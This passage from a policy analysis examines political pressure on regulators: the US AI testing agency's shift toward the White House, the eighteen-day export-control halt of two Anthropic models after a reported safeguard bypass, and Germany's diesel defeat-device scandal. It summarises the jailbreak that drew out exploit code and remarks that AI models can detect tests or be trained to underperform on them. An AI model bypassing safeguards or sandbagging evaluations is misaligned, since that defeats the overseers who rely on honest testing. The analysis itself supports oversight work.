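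On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed officials. One of them, from the Commerce Department, said Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage CAISI six months earlier, which would have been around the time of Burns's removal. If this is correct, Cairncross was already one of CAISI's managers when he reportedly told it to stop publishing.

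The AP then reported on 8 November that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff from repercussions. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, but said in a statement that Trump would ensure "continued U.S. leadership on SI", meaning "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI.

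There is a reasonable argument for bringing CAISI closer to the White House. A White House official told The Information that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Officials near the decision-makers might also have had more say in the June decision about Anthropic's models. According to the AP story, some people think the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics worry that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry.

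Someone who briefs the president's advisers every week has more chances to be heard, but the advisers also have more chances to suggest softer wording before anyone writes the finding down. An informal arrangement also leaves little for Congress or a court to examine later. The administration openly wants to stay ahead in AI. In October Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, his AI czar to coordinate the effort to keep the American lead.

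### How much of this is on the record

The table matches each event to the routes by which pressure can reach an evaluator, and separates confirmed facts from claims by unnamed sources.

| Event | Possible route | Confirmed | From unnamed sources only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming, June 2025 | Mandate | New name and duties | None |
| Burns replaced, April 2026 | Appointment and dismissal | Commerce chose someone else | White House objected to his Anthropic ties |
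| Web page removed, May 2026 | Control of publication | The page disappeared | None; the reason is unknown |
| Executive order, June 2026 | Moving the decision | Full text | Some officials thought it duplicated CAISI's work |
| Reports paused, June 2026 | Control of publication | No explicit official confirmation | The instruction and who gave it |
| Fall leaves, July 2026 | Appointment and dismissal, if he was pushed | He resigned | None; the reason is unknown |
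| White House reporting line, October and November 2026 | Moving the decision; self-censorship | No explicit official confirmation | The planned move and the informal request |

None of these accounts describes anyone altering a finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because outsiders have seen few of CAISI's evaluations. If someone had softened one, the public would have nothing to compare it with.

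A struggle between government offices could also explain much of what happened, without anyone wanting to protect a developer. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes a clash between Cairncross and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who was worried about what Mythos could do to the financial sector. The officials who restricted CAISI's publications appear to have wanted more secrecy and a bigger role for the security agencies, not an end to the tests. The events of 2026 are therefore much better evidence that officials can easily silence CAISI than that they did so to protect a national champion. Officials could use the same powers if a finding threatened one.

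### The British counterpart

The UK AI Security Institute has no regulatory powers either, but it is much larger. The AP puts CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget. Transformer's higher figure for 2026 includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Both sources' comparisons imply that the British budget is roughly $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. CAISI is probably shorter of staff than of skill, since many people consider its experts among the best in Washington.

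The British institute's findings are also easier to see. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that British testers found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that don't appear in these reports, but then the public can't credit it for them or hold anyone responsible for ignoring them.

The British institute is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became its interim director in September 2025. These ties seem to have given the institute influence, and it works with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre. An evaluator can therefore be close to the head of government without being silenced, at least while it keeps publishing its results.

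British ministers have also narrowed their institute's mandate. In February 2025 they renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This resembles what Lutnick did four months later, although ministers can have good reasons to narrow an institute's work.

The British institute has an easier task than CAISI because, like the European Commission, it mostly judges foreign companies. A finding that stopped an OpenAI or Anthropic model would do relatively little harm to the British government. Among the leading developers, Britain's closest equivalent to a national champion is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. A finding that halted one of its models would put the institute under pressure closer to what CAISI would face.

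## The eighteen-day halt of Anthropic's models in June 2026

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an order, and by that night the company had taken its two newest models offline worldwide. The order restricted access to models Anthropic had already released, but left the company free to train new ones. The government had never before limited the release of an advanced AI model. It withdrew the order eighteen days later, without publishing any finding that the models had crossed a danger threshold.

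### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend computer systems, through Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the general public with several layers of protection, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests that look like hacking.

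Officials were already unhappy about who had access to an earlier version of Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off access quickly when the government asked. The Post also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

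On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate. Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the matter on a scheduled call about something else, and White House officials sent him to Bessent. Cai and Haslett were told that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback (*Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, 2026). Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

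Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met that Friday morning. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to officials three times that day and argued that the bypass was narrow. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

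### Why a rule about foreigners affected everyone

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. The Commerce Department can impose this requirement immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has regularly sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026).

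The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before making either model available abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The licence requirement therefore also covered foreign users in the United States and many of Anthropic's own staff.

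Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any breach. Because of that threat, and because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Peter Swire, a former adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, told Scientific American that the administration may have wanted exactly this outcome.

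Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two legal powers that the letter cited. A 2018 statute lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation covers exports that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might obtain. The department had not previously used either power to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

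It is also doubtful that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as an export. The user sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. Between 2009 and 2014, the export control bureau concluded in three opinions that remote access to cloud software was not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under the law, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not adequately cover it.

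Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, nevertheless found the government's authority plausible, partly because some of a model's answers might count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that Lutnick's letter restricted the models without mentioning particular answers. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the controls a week later.

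### Who decided, and on what evidence

Amazon's researchers had used prompts to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had allowed routine defensive work but none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

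Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but some outsiders agreed. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Anthropic accepted that a bypass existed, but the two sides disagreed about how much it mattered. The government had no published standard for deciding that, and Anthropic admits that the industry had none either.

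CAISI could have helped settle the question. It seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown, according to Transformer, and its director, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. CAISI's work seems to have had little effect on the decision, but Kessler gave Congress a different impression. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and came from an evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that does assessments.

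According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If that was their view of the original safeguards, the government's testers thought much better of them than the officials who shut the model down. Both views could be right, because strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. But CAISI has published nothing about its tests, so the public knows its opinion only from Anthropic, the company it was testing.

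The government's position before the release is just as hard to establish. A source close to Anthropic first told Axios that the company had notified officials several times and they had not objected. Anthropic later said it had received explicit approval, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). An administration official countered that Anthropic had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

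Lutnick signed the order, but Bessent had received Amazon's complaint and was already leading the response to Mythos. Cairncross and Wiles were also closely involved. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a "war of influence" among people with access to the president. No public record shows whose judgment settled it.

### How the order ended

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and Fall held technical meetings with them starting on Monday. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Pressure to restore access was growing, some of it from inside the government. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening the models. Defense One (2026) reports that some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos too.

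Foreign governments also wanted the models back. Lutnick spent part of the G7 summit in France discussing wider access to advanced AI with other countries. European officials and other allies were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick for his legal basis, technical evaluations and criteria, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026).

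On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 American companies and agencies to use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable stayed offline. On 30 June he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had made several concessions:

- It trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
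- It promised government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with its own staff to help.
- It agreed to tell the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and malicious activity, and to share its threat reports before publishing them.
- It offered computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.
- It undertook to work on voluntary security standards with the government and other developers.

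Only the classifier dealt directly with the flaw Amazon had reported. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials initially insisted on safeguards nobody could bypass, and Anthropic says such safeguards are probably impossible for any model. The government therefore seems to have settled for much less than it first demanded. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic also had reason to compromise, since open hostility with the administration could have spoiled its plans to go public.

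Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman report that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. A published threshold finding would have given Anthropic something definite to fix or contest. Without one, the company had to negotiate until the officials were satisfied.

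### Security, retaliation or improvisation

The security concern was reasonable to investigate. Anthropic had described Mythos-class models as too dangerous for general release, so a hole in Fable's safeguards might have given anyone access to those abilities. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reports that officials also suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says officials did not raise this suspicion during the talks about the jailbreak. Officials told Axios that they left other developers alone because no other model had reached the level of Mythos.

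That reason would be convincing if the bypass had given users abilities unique to Mythos. Anthropic's tests indicate that it did not, and the government has published nothing to rebut them. On the evidence now public, the security case supports a quick investigation more strongly than a worldwide shutdown.

People suspected retaliation because Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to break with the company. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). David Sacks, another Trump adviser, denied any link to the Pentagon dispute.

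Some evidence suggests officials weren't planning to cripple the company. Wiles had helped reopen communication with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, and she and Bessent later pushed to restore its models. But resentment may have made officials less patient. One official told Axios that some colleagues had wanted to give Anthropic another chance and that the company "screwed us". Another source said the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

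Improvisation explains the order's form better than either of these. President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before, and the agencies had until August to work out its voluntary testing scheme. Officials had no agreed way to grade a jailbreak and no power designed for withdrawing a model, so they used export law. Five members of the U.S. Senate (2026) later called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable" and asked how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. The think tank CNAS (2026) recommended a standing process for receiving jailbreak reports, assessing their severity and choosing a response.

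The most likely account combines all three. A security report started events, a bad relationship probably made the government less patient, and the lack of a procedure left it with a very crude response. Outsiders cannot be sure how much the relationship mattered, because the government has published no reasoning to compare with the evidence. Even officials who acted in good faith therefore cannot dispel the suspicion that they were punishing a company they disliked.

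### The delay to OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI had better relations with the administration, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at the G7 summit. But about a week later, Cairncross's office and the White House science office asked the company to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. The request makes the order against Anthropic look less like a campaign against one company.

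The government treated OpenAI more gently, however. OpenAI had been showing officials GPT-5.6 for a month, and the model launched on 26 June with about 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI went along with the government's request for a restricted launch but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default". Holmberg reports in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) that the administration dropped the restrictions in early July and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July.

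Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need permission. That was formally true, but OpenAI had just watched the government shut down its main rival's models in an afternoon. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

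### The NSA's request on cryptography

The government later tried to influence research itself. On 3 December the New York Times, relying on unnamed sources, reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

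*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

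It is unclear whether every company paused. Anthropic and OpenAI did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they had restricted access to their findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

This request came closer to a pause in development than the June order did, because it concerned work inside the laboratories. But it covered only one field of research, and the NSA apparently relied on persuasion. The agency had good reason to be discreet, since publicity could have alerted foreign governments to a promising line of attack. VandeHei also reports that the NSA has privately "rejected or pulled back" some advanced models. If so, the government may have stopped other models without the public knowing, and outsiders cannot check whether it treated favoured and disfavoured companies alike.

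## Germany's motor transport authority and the diesel scandal

Germany's diesel scandal is much better documented than the case of CAISI and Anthropic, where most of the American government's records are still secret, because a German parliamentary committee obtained many of the files and questioned the officials. For years Volkswagen and other carmakers had sold diesel cars that met emissions limits in the official test but exceeded them on the road, and the motor transport authority, which had approved the cars, did not notice. When it finally investigated, it sent parts of its draft report to some of the manufacturers.

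### Approval by paperwork

The Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt (KBA), Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority, decides whether a new type of car meets legal standards, including limits on exhaust gases. It can also order a manufacturer to repair cars already on the road. The KBA answers to the transport ministry, which also looks after the car industry. The industry employed about 800,000 people in Germany at the time of the scandal, and the state of Lower Saxony holds a fifth of the voting rights in Volkswagen, a clear example of a national champion.

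The KBA's president, Ekhard Zinke, explained the approval process to a committee of the German parliament in January 2017. According to the transcript (Deutscher Bundestag, *Stenografisches Protokoll der 22. Sitzung*, 2017), a manufacturer chose its own testing company from those the KBA recognised. The testing company wrote a report, and KBA staff compared its figures with the rules. They handled about 20,000 approvals a year, many of them for parts or small changes, and did not examine the cars' software. A manufacturer could also go to another EU country's authority, since an approval from any of them was valid throughout the EU.

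A 2007 EU regulation bans defeat devices, which it defines as anything in a car, including software, that makes the exhaust cleaning less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. It allows exceptions, chiefly where a device is necessary to protect the engine from damage and keep the car safe to drive. Volkswagen's software was a blatant defeat device because it recognised the official laboratory test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test.

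A "thermal window" is a less obvious kind of defeat device. The car fully cleans its exhaust only within a certain range of outside temperatures. *Abgasskandal* (Behrens, 2018) describes cars that cleaned their exhaust properly only between 20 and 30 °C, the temperature range of the official test, and reduced the cleaning below about 15 to 17 °C. Germany's average temperature is about 10 °C. The manufacturers said that colder air would clog the engine with deposits. Behrens chaired the Bundestag inquiry, but *Abgasskandal* is the dissenting report of his party, Die Linke, and is openly hostile to the government.

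### How the cheating came to light

Scientists at the European Commission had noticed years earlier that diesel cars emitted more nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs, on the road than in the laboratory. Alois Krasenbrink, who led the work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, told the inquiry that his team had driven twelve cars on the road with portable measuring equipment between 2007 and 2010 (Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografisches Protokoll der 25. Sitzung* (2017)). Six were diesels, from several manufacturers, and all six showed the problem. The team published its results from 2007 onwards but could not tell what caused the gap. In 2011 the Commission responded by setting up a working group to design a better test.

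Americans found the cause after researchers at West Virginia University, working for an environmental research group, measured two Volkswagen diesels in 2014 that far exceeded the legal limit on the road. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California's environmental regulator spent more than a year pressing Volkswagen for an explanation. The company confessed after the regulators threatened to withhold approval from its 2016 models, and the EPA made the accusation public on 18 September 2015.

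Zinke learned of the scandal from the television news. He told the committee he had not known the term "defeat device" before then, although the regulation had defined it eight years earlier. He also said that the KBA had always had the right to demand details of a car's software if it had doubts, but that it had never had any. Behrens cites another witness, who said that in 2011 the authorities required two manufacturers to widen the "thermal window", the temperature range in which their exhaust cleaning worked. If that is right, some staff knew about thermal windows four years before their president says he did.

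None of this proves that anyone in the German government told the KBA not to look for the software. The KBA checks 20,000 sets of papers a year and loses business to other countries if it is difficult to deal with, so it could have missed a great deal without instructions. But it had the legal power it needed to find the software and did not use it.

American regulators acted partly because it was politically easy to accuse a German company, but they had also pursued American ones. In 1998 they reached a settlement over similar devices with Caterpillar, Cummins and other truck engine makers, several of them American. They were also more used to testing cars themselves.

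### A compulsory recall for Volkswagen only

The transport minister, Alexander Dobrindt, appointed an investigation commission within days of the EPA's announcement. *VW-Fall Bericht der Untersuchungskommission* (BMVI, 2015), the transport ministry's interim report, lists the commission's members as Zinke, two of his KBA colleagues and ministry officials, with a professor of engine technology from Munich as scientific adviser. The KBA was therefore helping to investigate a scandal it had failed to prevent, and the commission was not asked to examine the KBA's own conduct. The transport ministry left the environment ministry and its expert agency out of the commission, saying it wanted to get to the truth as fast as possible.

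On 15 October 2015 the KBA ordered Volkswagen to remove the illegal software from 2.46 million cars in Germany, and Volkswagen did not appeal. The KBA acted quickly and firmly, but the case was unusually easy because Volkswagen had already confessed to American authorities. Behrens quotes a KBA lawyer as saying that Volkswagen's legal opinion had made his job very simple, and that the company had not formally argued that the software protected the engine.

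The KBA then tested 53 models from many manufacturers, using a method designed to catch software that recognises a test. Staff picked cars from rental firms or the production line and sent them to a different testing company from the one that had handled the original approval. The testers ran the official test with a warm engine as well as a cold one, swapped the test's two halves, and drove it 10% faster and 10% slower. They also tested nearly all the cars at 10 °C and on the road. Zinke said nobody else in Europe had investigated so intensively.

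The commission published its report on 22 April 2016 and sorted the cars by what it had concluded about them:

- Cars with Volkswagen's EA 189 engine had an illegal defeat device and were already under the compulsory recall.
- A "grey zone", as Zinke called it, contained models from Audi, Mercedes, Opel, Porsche and others. They had high emissions on the road, and their makers' explanations left doubts. German manufacturers agreed to improve about 630,000 of these cars voluntarily.
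- The remaining cars needed no action. Behrens objects that they included an Audi A3 that emitted three times the legal limit on the road.

Some Volkswagen vans and pickups in the grey zone polluted more on the road than the cars under compulsory recall. When the committee asked why, Zinke replied that high emissions alone did not make a device illegal. He was right about the law, because the emissions limit then applied only to the laboratory test. A device's legality therefore depended on whether the manufacturer could justify its software.

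The commission accepted a very generous standard for when a device was allowed. Its report said the regulation could be read as allowing one whenever there were reasons, "however small", to protect the engine. The phrase came from a legal opinion by a professor who had also warned against reading the exception so broadly that it defeated the ban's purpose.

The KBA sought no penalties against manufacturers for selling the cars. Prosecutors in Braunschweig did fine Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018.

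### What changed in the report

According to Clean Energy Wire's *Federal Motor Transport Authority sugarcoated investigation reports* (2017), the newspaper Bild obtained an earlier draft of the commission's report in which the KBA had written that the Porsche Macan contained a "defeat device, according to regulation". After Porsche intervened, the published version said that the function could be seen as "a modification of the emissions performance of the exhaust system".

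This small change matters because "defeat device" is a legal term that requires the manufacturer to show that an exception applies, whereas a "modification of the emissions performance" has no legal consequences. The Green party concluded that the ministry had known since early 2016 that Porsche was breaking the law, according to The Local's *Govt accused of helping Porsche cover up emissions cheating*. That slightly overstates the case, because some defeat devices are legal and the draft did not yet describe this one as illegal. In July 2017, however, the ministry ordered Porsche to recall 22,000 cars across Europe, and Dobrindt told reporters that the Cayenne and the Macan contained "illegal" software.

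The ministry did not deny Bild's account. It said that discussing technical questions with manufacturers was normal and necessary, and that authorities in other countries did the same. Zinke told the committee that the KBA did not usually send drafts to manufacturers, and that when it did, it only wanted to check that it had the facts right. He remembered one case involving Mercedes but could not say how many such cases there had been. He argued that nothing would be worse than publishing a judgment based on a mistake when "immense economic questions" were at stake.

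This is a good reason to show a company a technical description, because a regulator that gets the engineering wrong will rightly lose in court. But whether something counts as a defeat device is a legal judgment, so the Macan change does not fit Zinke's account.

The evidence about Opel is more mixed. A conservative committee member asked Zinke about claims that critical passages had disappeared from the report, and mentioned Opel. According to a Der Spiegel article that another member read out, Opel had objected that the draft on its Zafira suggested a breach of the law. Zinke had written to two colleagues that he found Opel's technical explanations understandable, and signed off "with industry-friendly greetings". He told the committee the sign-off was bitter sarcasm, because critics had called his staff lapdogs of the industry. In the same email, he called Opel's reading of "defeat device"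 rather bold, which suggests he disagreed with the company on the law. The published report still recorded a suspicion that two Opel models had illegal devices.

Other testimony suggests that the report as a whole was milder than the commission's views. Behrens cites Michael Odenwald, the senior ministry official who led the commission, who testified that in some cases it had thought a device illegal rather than merely doubted its legality. Perhaps the officials feared that they could not prove this in court under such a vague regulation. If so, they could have told the public that the law was too weak. Instead, readers learned only of "doubts", and the manufacturers escaped a compulsory recall.

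The ministry and the KBA met industry representatives 46 times and took more than two months to publish their results, according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report summarised in Clean Energy Wire's *This is how thoughtful the transport minister treats companies* (2018). The ministry said it was checking whether the results were plausible. With so many models under investigation, 46 meetings is not an outrageous number, but it looks worse given Behrens's claim that the commission refused to talk to Deutsche Umwelthilfe, an environmental group that had made its own measurements.

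Behrens also reports that the ministry kept its carbon dioxide measurements secret. Owners could have used them to claim compensation if their cars burned more fuel than advertised. The ministry argued that releasing the figures would endanger "the welfare of the Federation", a category that normally covers state secrets.

The American findings did not always help either. In November 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche of using defeat devices in their 3.0-litre engines too. The following month the ministry called this a special problem of American law and said the KBA's first checks had found nothing wrong with the European versions, though the investigation was continuing. The Porsche recall came nineteen months later. By then the Greens were complaining, in a parliamentary question reproduced in Bundesregierung's *Vorgehensweise der Untersuchungskommission bei Abschalteinrichtungen*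 (2017), that outsiders rather than the government had once again discovered an unknown device.

### The parliamentary inquiries

The Bundestag inquiry produced most of this evidence, but the governing parties had a majority on the committee. Their draft conclusions blamed Volkswagen alone and cleared the government and its agencies, according to Clean Energy Wire's *That’s how the coalition wants to whitewash the carmakers* (2017), which summarises an article in Der Spiegel. The transcripts have been more useful than the committee's conclusions, because opposition members could call witnesses and question them about their own emails, and anyone can now read the answers.

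The European Parliament, where no national government commands a majority, was much harsher. Its inquiry found that EU countries had broken the law through their "failure to organise an efficient market surveillance system", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany*. It also criticised the Commission, which had known for years how much diesel cars polluted on the road but had not made national authorities investigate why.

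### The lawsuit in Schleswig

In June 2016 the KBA approved new software for a Volkswagen Golf. The software no longer detected the official test, but it still cleaned the exhaust fully only above about 15 °C, a restriction known as a thermal window. Deutsche Umwelthilfe asked the administrative court in Schleswig to declare the approval unlawful.

The group first had to show that it was allowed to sue. German law generally lets people challenge an official decision only if it violates their own rights, and an environmental group cannot claim that exhaust fumes harm its own health. The Schleswig court referred the question to the European Court of Justice, which ruled in November 2022 that recognised environmental groups must be able to challenge the approval of a car. It relied partly on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to the courts in environmental matters.

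The same judgment limited the exception for protecting the engine. A thermal window is lawful only if it prevents sudden damage serious enough to make driving dangerous, and never if it would operate for most of the year. The court had already ruled in 2020 that wear and clogging did not justify a defeat device, so the "however small" standard was wrong.

The Schleswig administrative court declared the KBA's approval of the software unlawful in February 2023, and the higher administrative court also found it unlawful on 25 September 2025. By then, the cars had been polluting for more than nine years since the approval.

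### A second authority in Brussels

Before the scandal, the authority that had approved a car was almost the only one that could act against it. Germany ran into this problem with Fiat. German testers found that one Fiat model reduced its exhaust cleaning after about 22 minutes, slightly longer than the official test, which takes about 20. Italy had approved the car and defended it, and the dispute went to the Commission for mediation. The KBA was thus willing to suspect an Italian manufacturer whose explanations were thin, and Italian officials were as protective of Fiat as the Germans had been of their own companies.

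EU rules adopted in 2018 and in effect since September 2020 allow the Commission to test cars itself, order recalls throughout the Union and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car. They also require national authorities to test a minimum number of cars already on the market. The German ministry had argued in December 2015 that Europe needed no new authority for this. The EU did not create one, but a body outside the manufacturer's home country can now overrule the home authority.

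Of these corrections, only the American one exposed Volkswagen's cheating. The EPA and its Californian counterpart could test the cars independently, and Volkswagen needed their approval to keep selling in a large market. The lawsuit in Schleswig came much too late to stop the pollution, but it corrected the KBA's reading of the law for all later cases. In terms of the error-cost rule, it also gave the authority more to lose by missing a danger, because the authority may now have to defend a lenient decision in court. The Commission's new powers may work faster, if the Commission is willing to use them against a large member state.

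### How far the comparison with AI holds

The car regulators had a much clearer rule than an AI evaluator would. Diesel cars of the same generation as Volkswagen's were allowed to emit up to 180 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre in the test, which a laboratory can measure. No instrument measures whether an AI model can break into "many" well-defended systems. If officials could blur a finding about measured emissions, they should find it easier to blur one about an AI model's capabilities.

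The German dispute, however, was mostly about whether manufacturers had good enough reasons for using an exception for what was "necessary to protect the engine", and seldom about measured emissions. AI rules are likely to have similar exceptions. OpenAI's framework allows work on a model with Critical capabilities to continue if the safeguards are strong enough, and "strong enough" could be disputed in the same way. An institute could report a model's capabilities honestly and still accept a weak argument about its safeguards.

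Outsiders would also find it harder to check an AI evaluation than an emissions test. Felix Domke, a software developer, examined a rented Opel Zafira and found that the car reduced its exhaust cleaning above 145 km/h and at high altitude. He sent his findings to the KBA in May 2016, and that summer the agency hired him to check Opel's improved software. Outsiders can't rent an unreleased AI model, and a foreign regulator may not be able to get one either, which would leave it with less to work with than the Americans had in 2014.

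Some AI models, like the cars in the diesel scandal, behave differently when they detect a test, and a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test of dangerous abilities. An AI institute could reasonably copy the KBA's later method, which used altered tests and unannounced conditions.

A lawsuit like the one in Schleswig would face two further obstacles in the United States. First, no treaty like the Aarhus Convention covers AI, and federal courts hear only plaintiffs who can show that they have suffered or will imminently suffer a concrete injury. An Anthropic customer could sue over the June 2026 order because it had lost access to a product, but when an evaluator keeps quiet about a national champion, customers keep their access and have no such injury. Second, Deutsche Umwelthilfe challenged a formal approval, and CAISI does not approve models. If CAISI said nothing about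 a dangerous model, a court would have no decision to annul.

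## Intelligence estimates under political pressure

Intelligence analysts, like the people who test AI models, often have to judge an uncertain danger from secret and incomplete evidence, for politicians who have already chosen a policy. Germany's car regulators, by contrast, could measure exhaust emissions. In the United States, the analysts' most formal product is the National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgment by the intelligence agencies on a question such as whether a country is building nuclear weapons. Historians can now compare some of these estimates with what was true at the time, but nobody can yet do this with CAISI's unpublished findings.

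### When leaders lean on analysts

Presidents can ignore intelligence estimates they dislike, but some risk a scandal by trying to change them. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, argues that they do this because they need the agencies' public support. Voters assume that spies know things nobody else does, so an estimate that supports the president's policy is very persuasive. Rovner thinks leaders try to change estimates only when they have publicly committed to a policy and some group at home can damage that policy or their careers.

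He compares two episodes from the Vietnam War. In 1964 analysts cast doubt on the main argument for American intervention, and President Johnson's officials ignored them. By 1967 Johnson had committed himself to a war of attrition and faced growing opposition in Congress and from protesters. When the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) estimated that the enemy was much larger than the military said, the White House forced the agency to accept the lower figure. The data were ambiguous and both sides had a plausible way of counting, but the White House would not tolerate visible disagreement.

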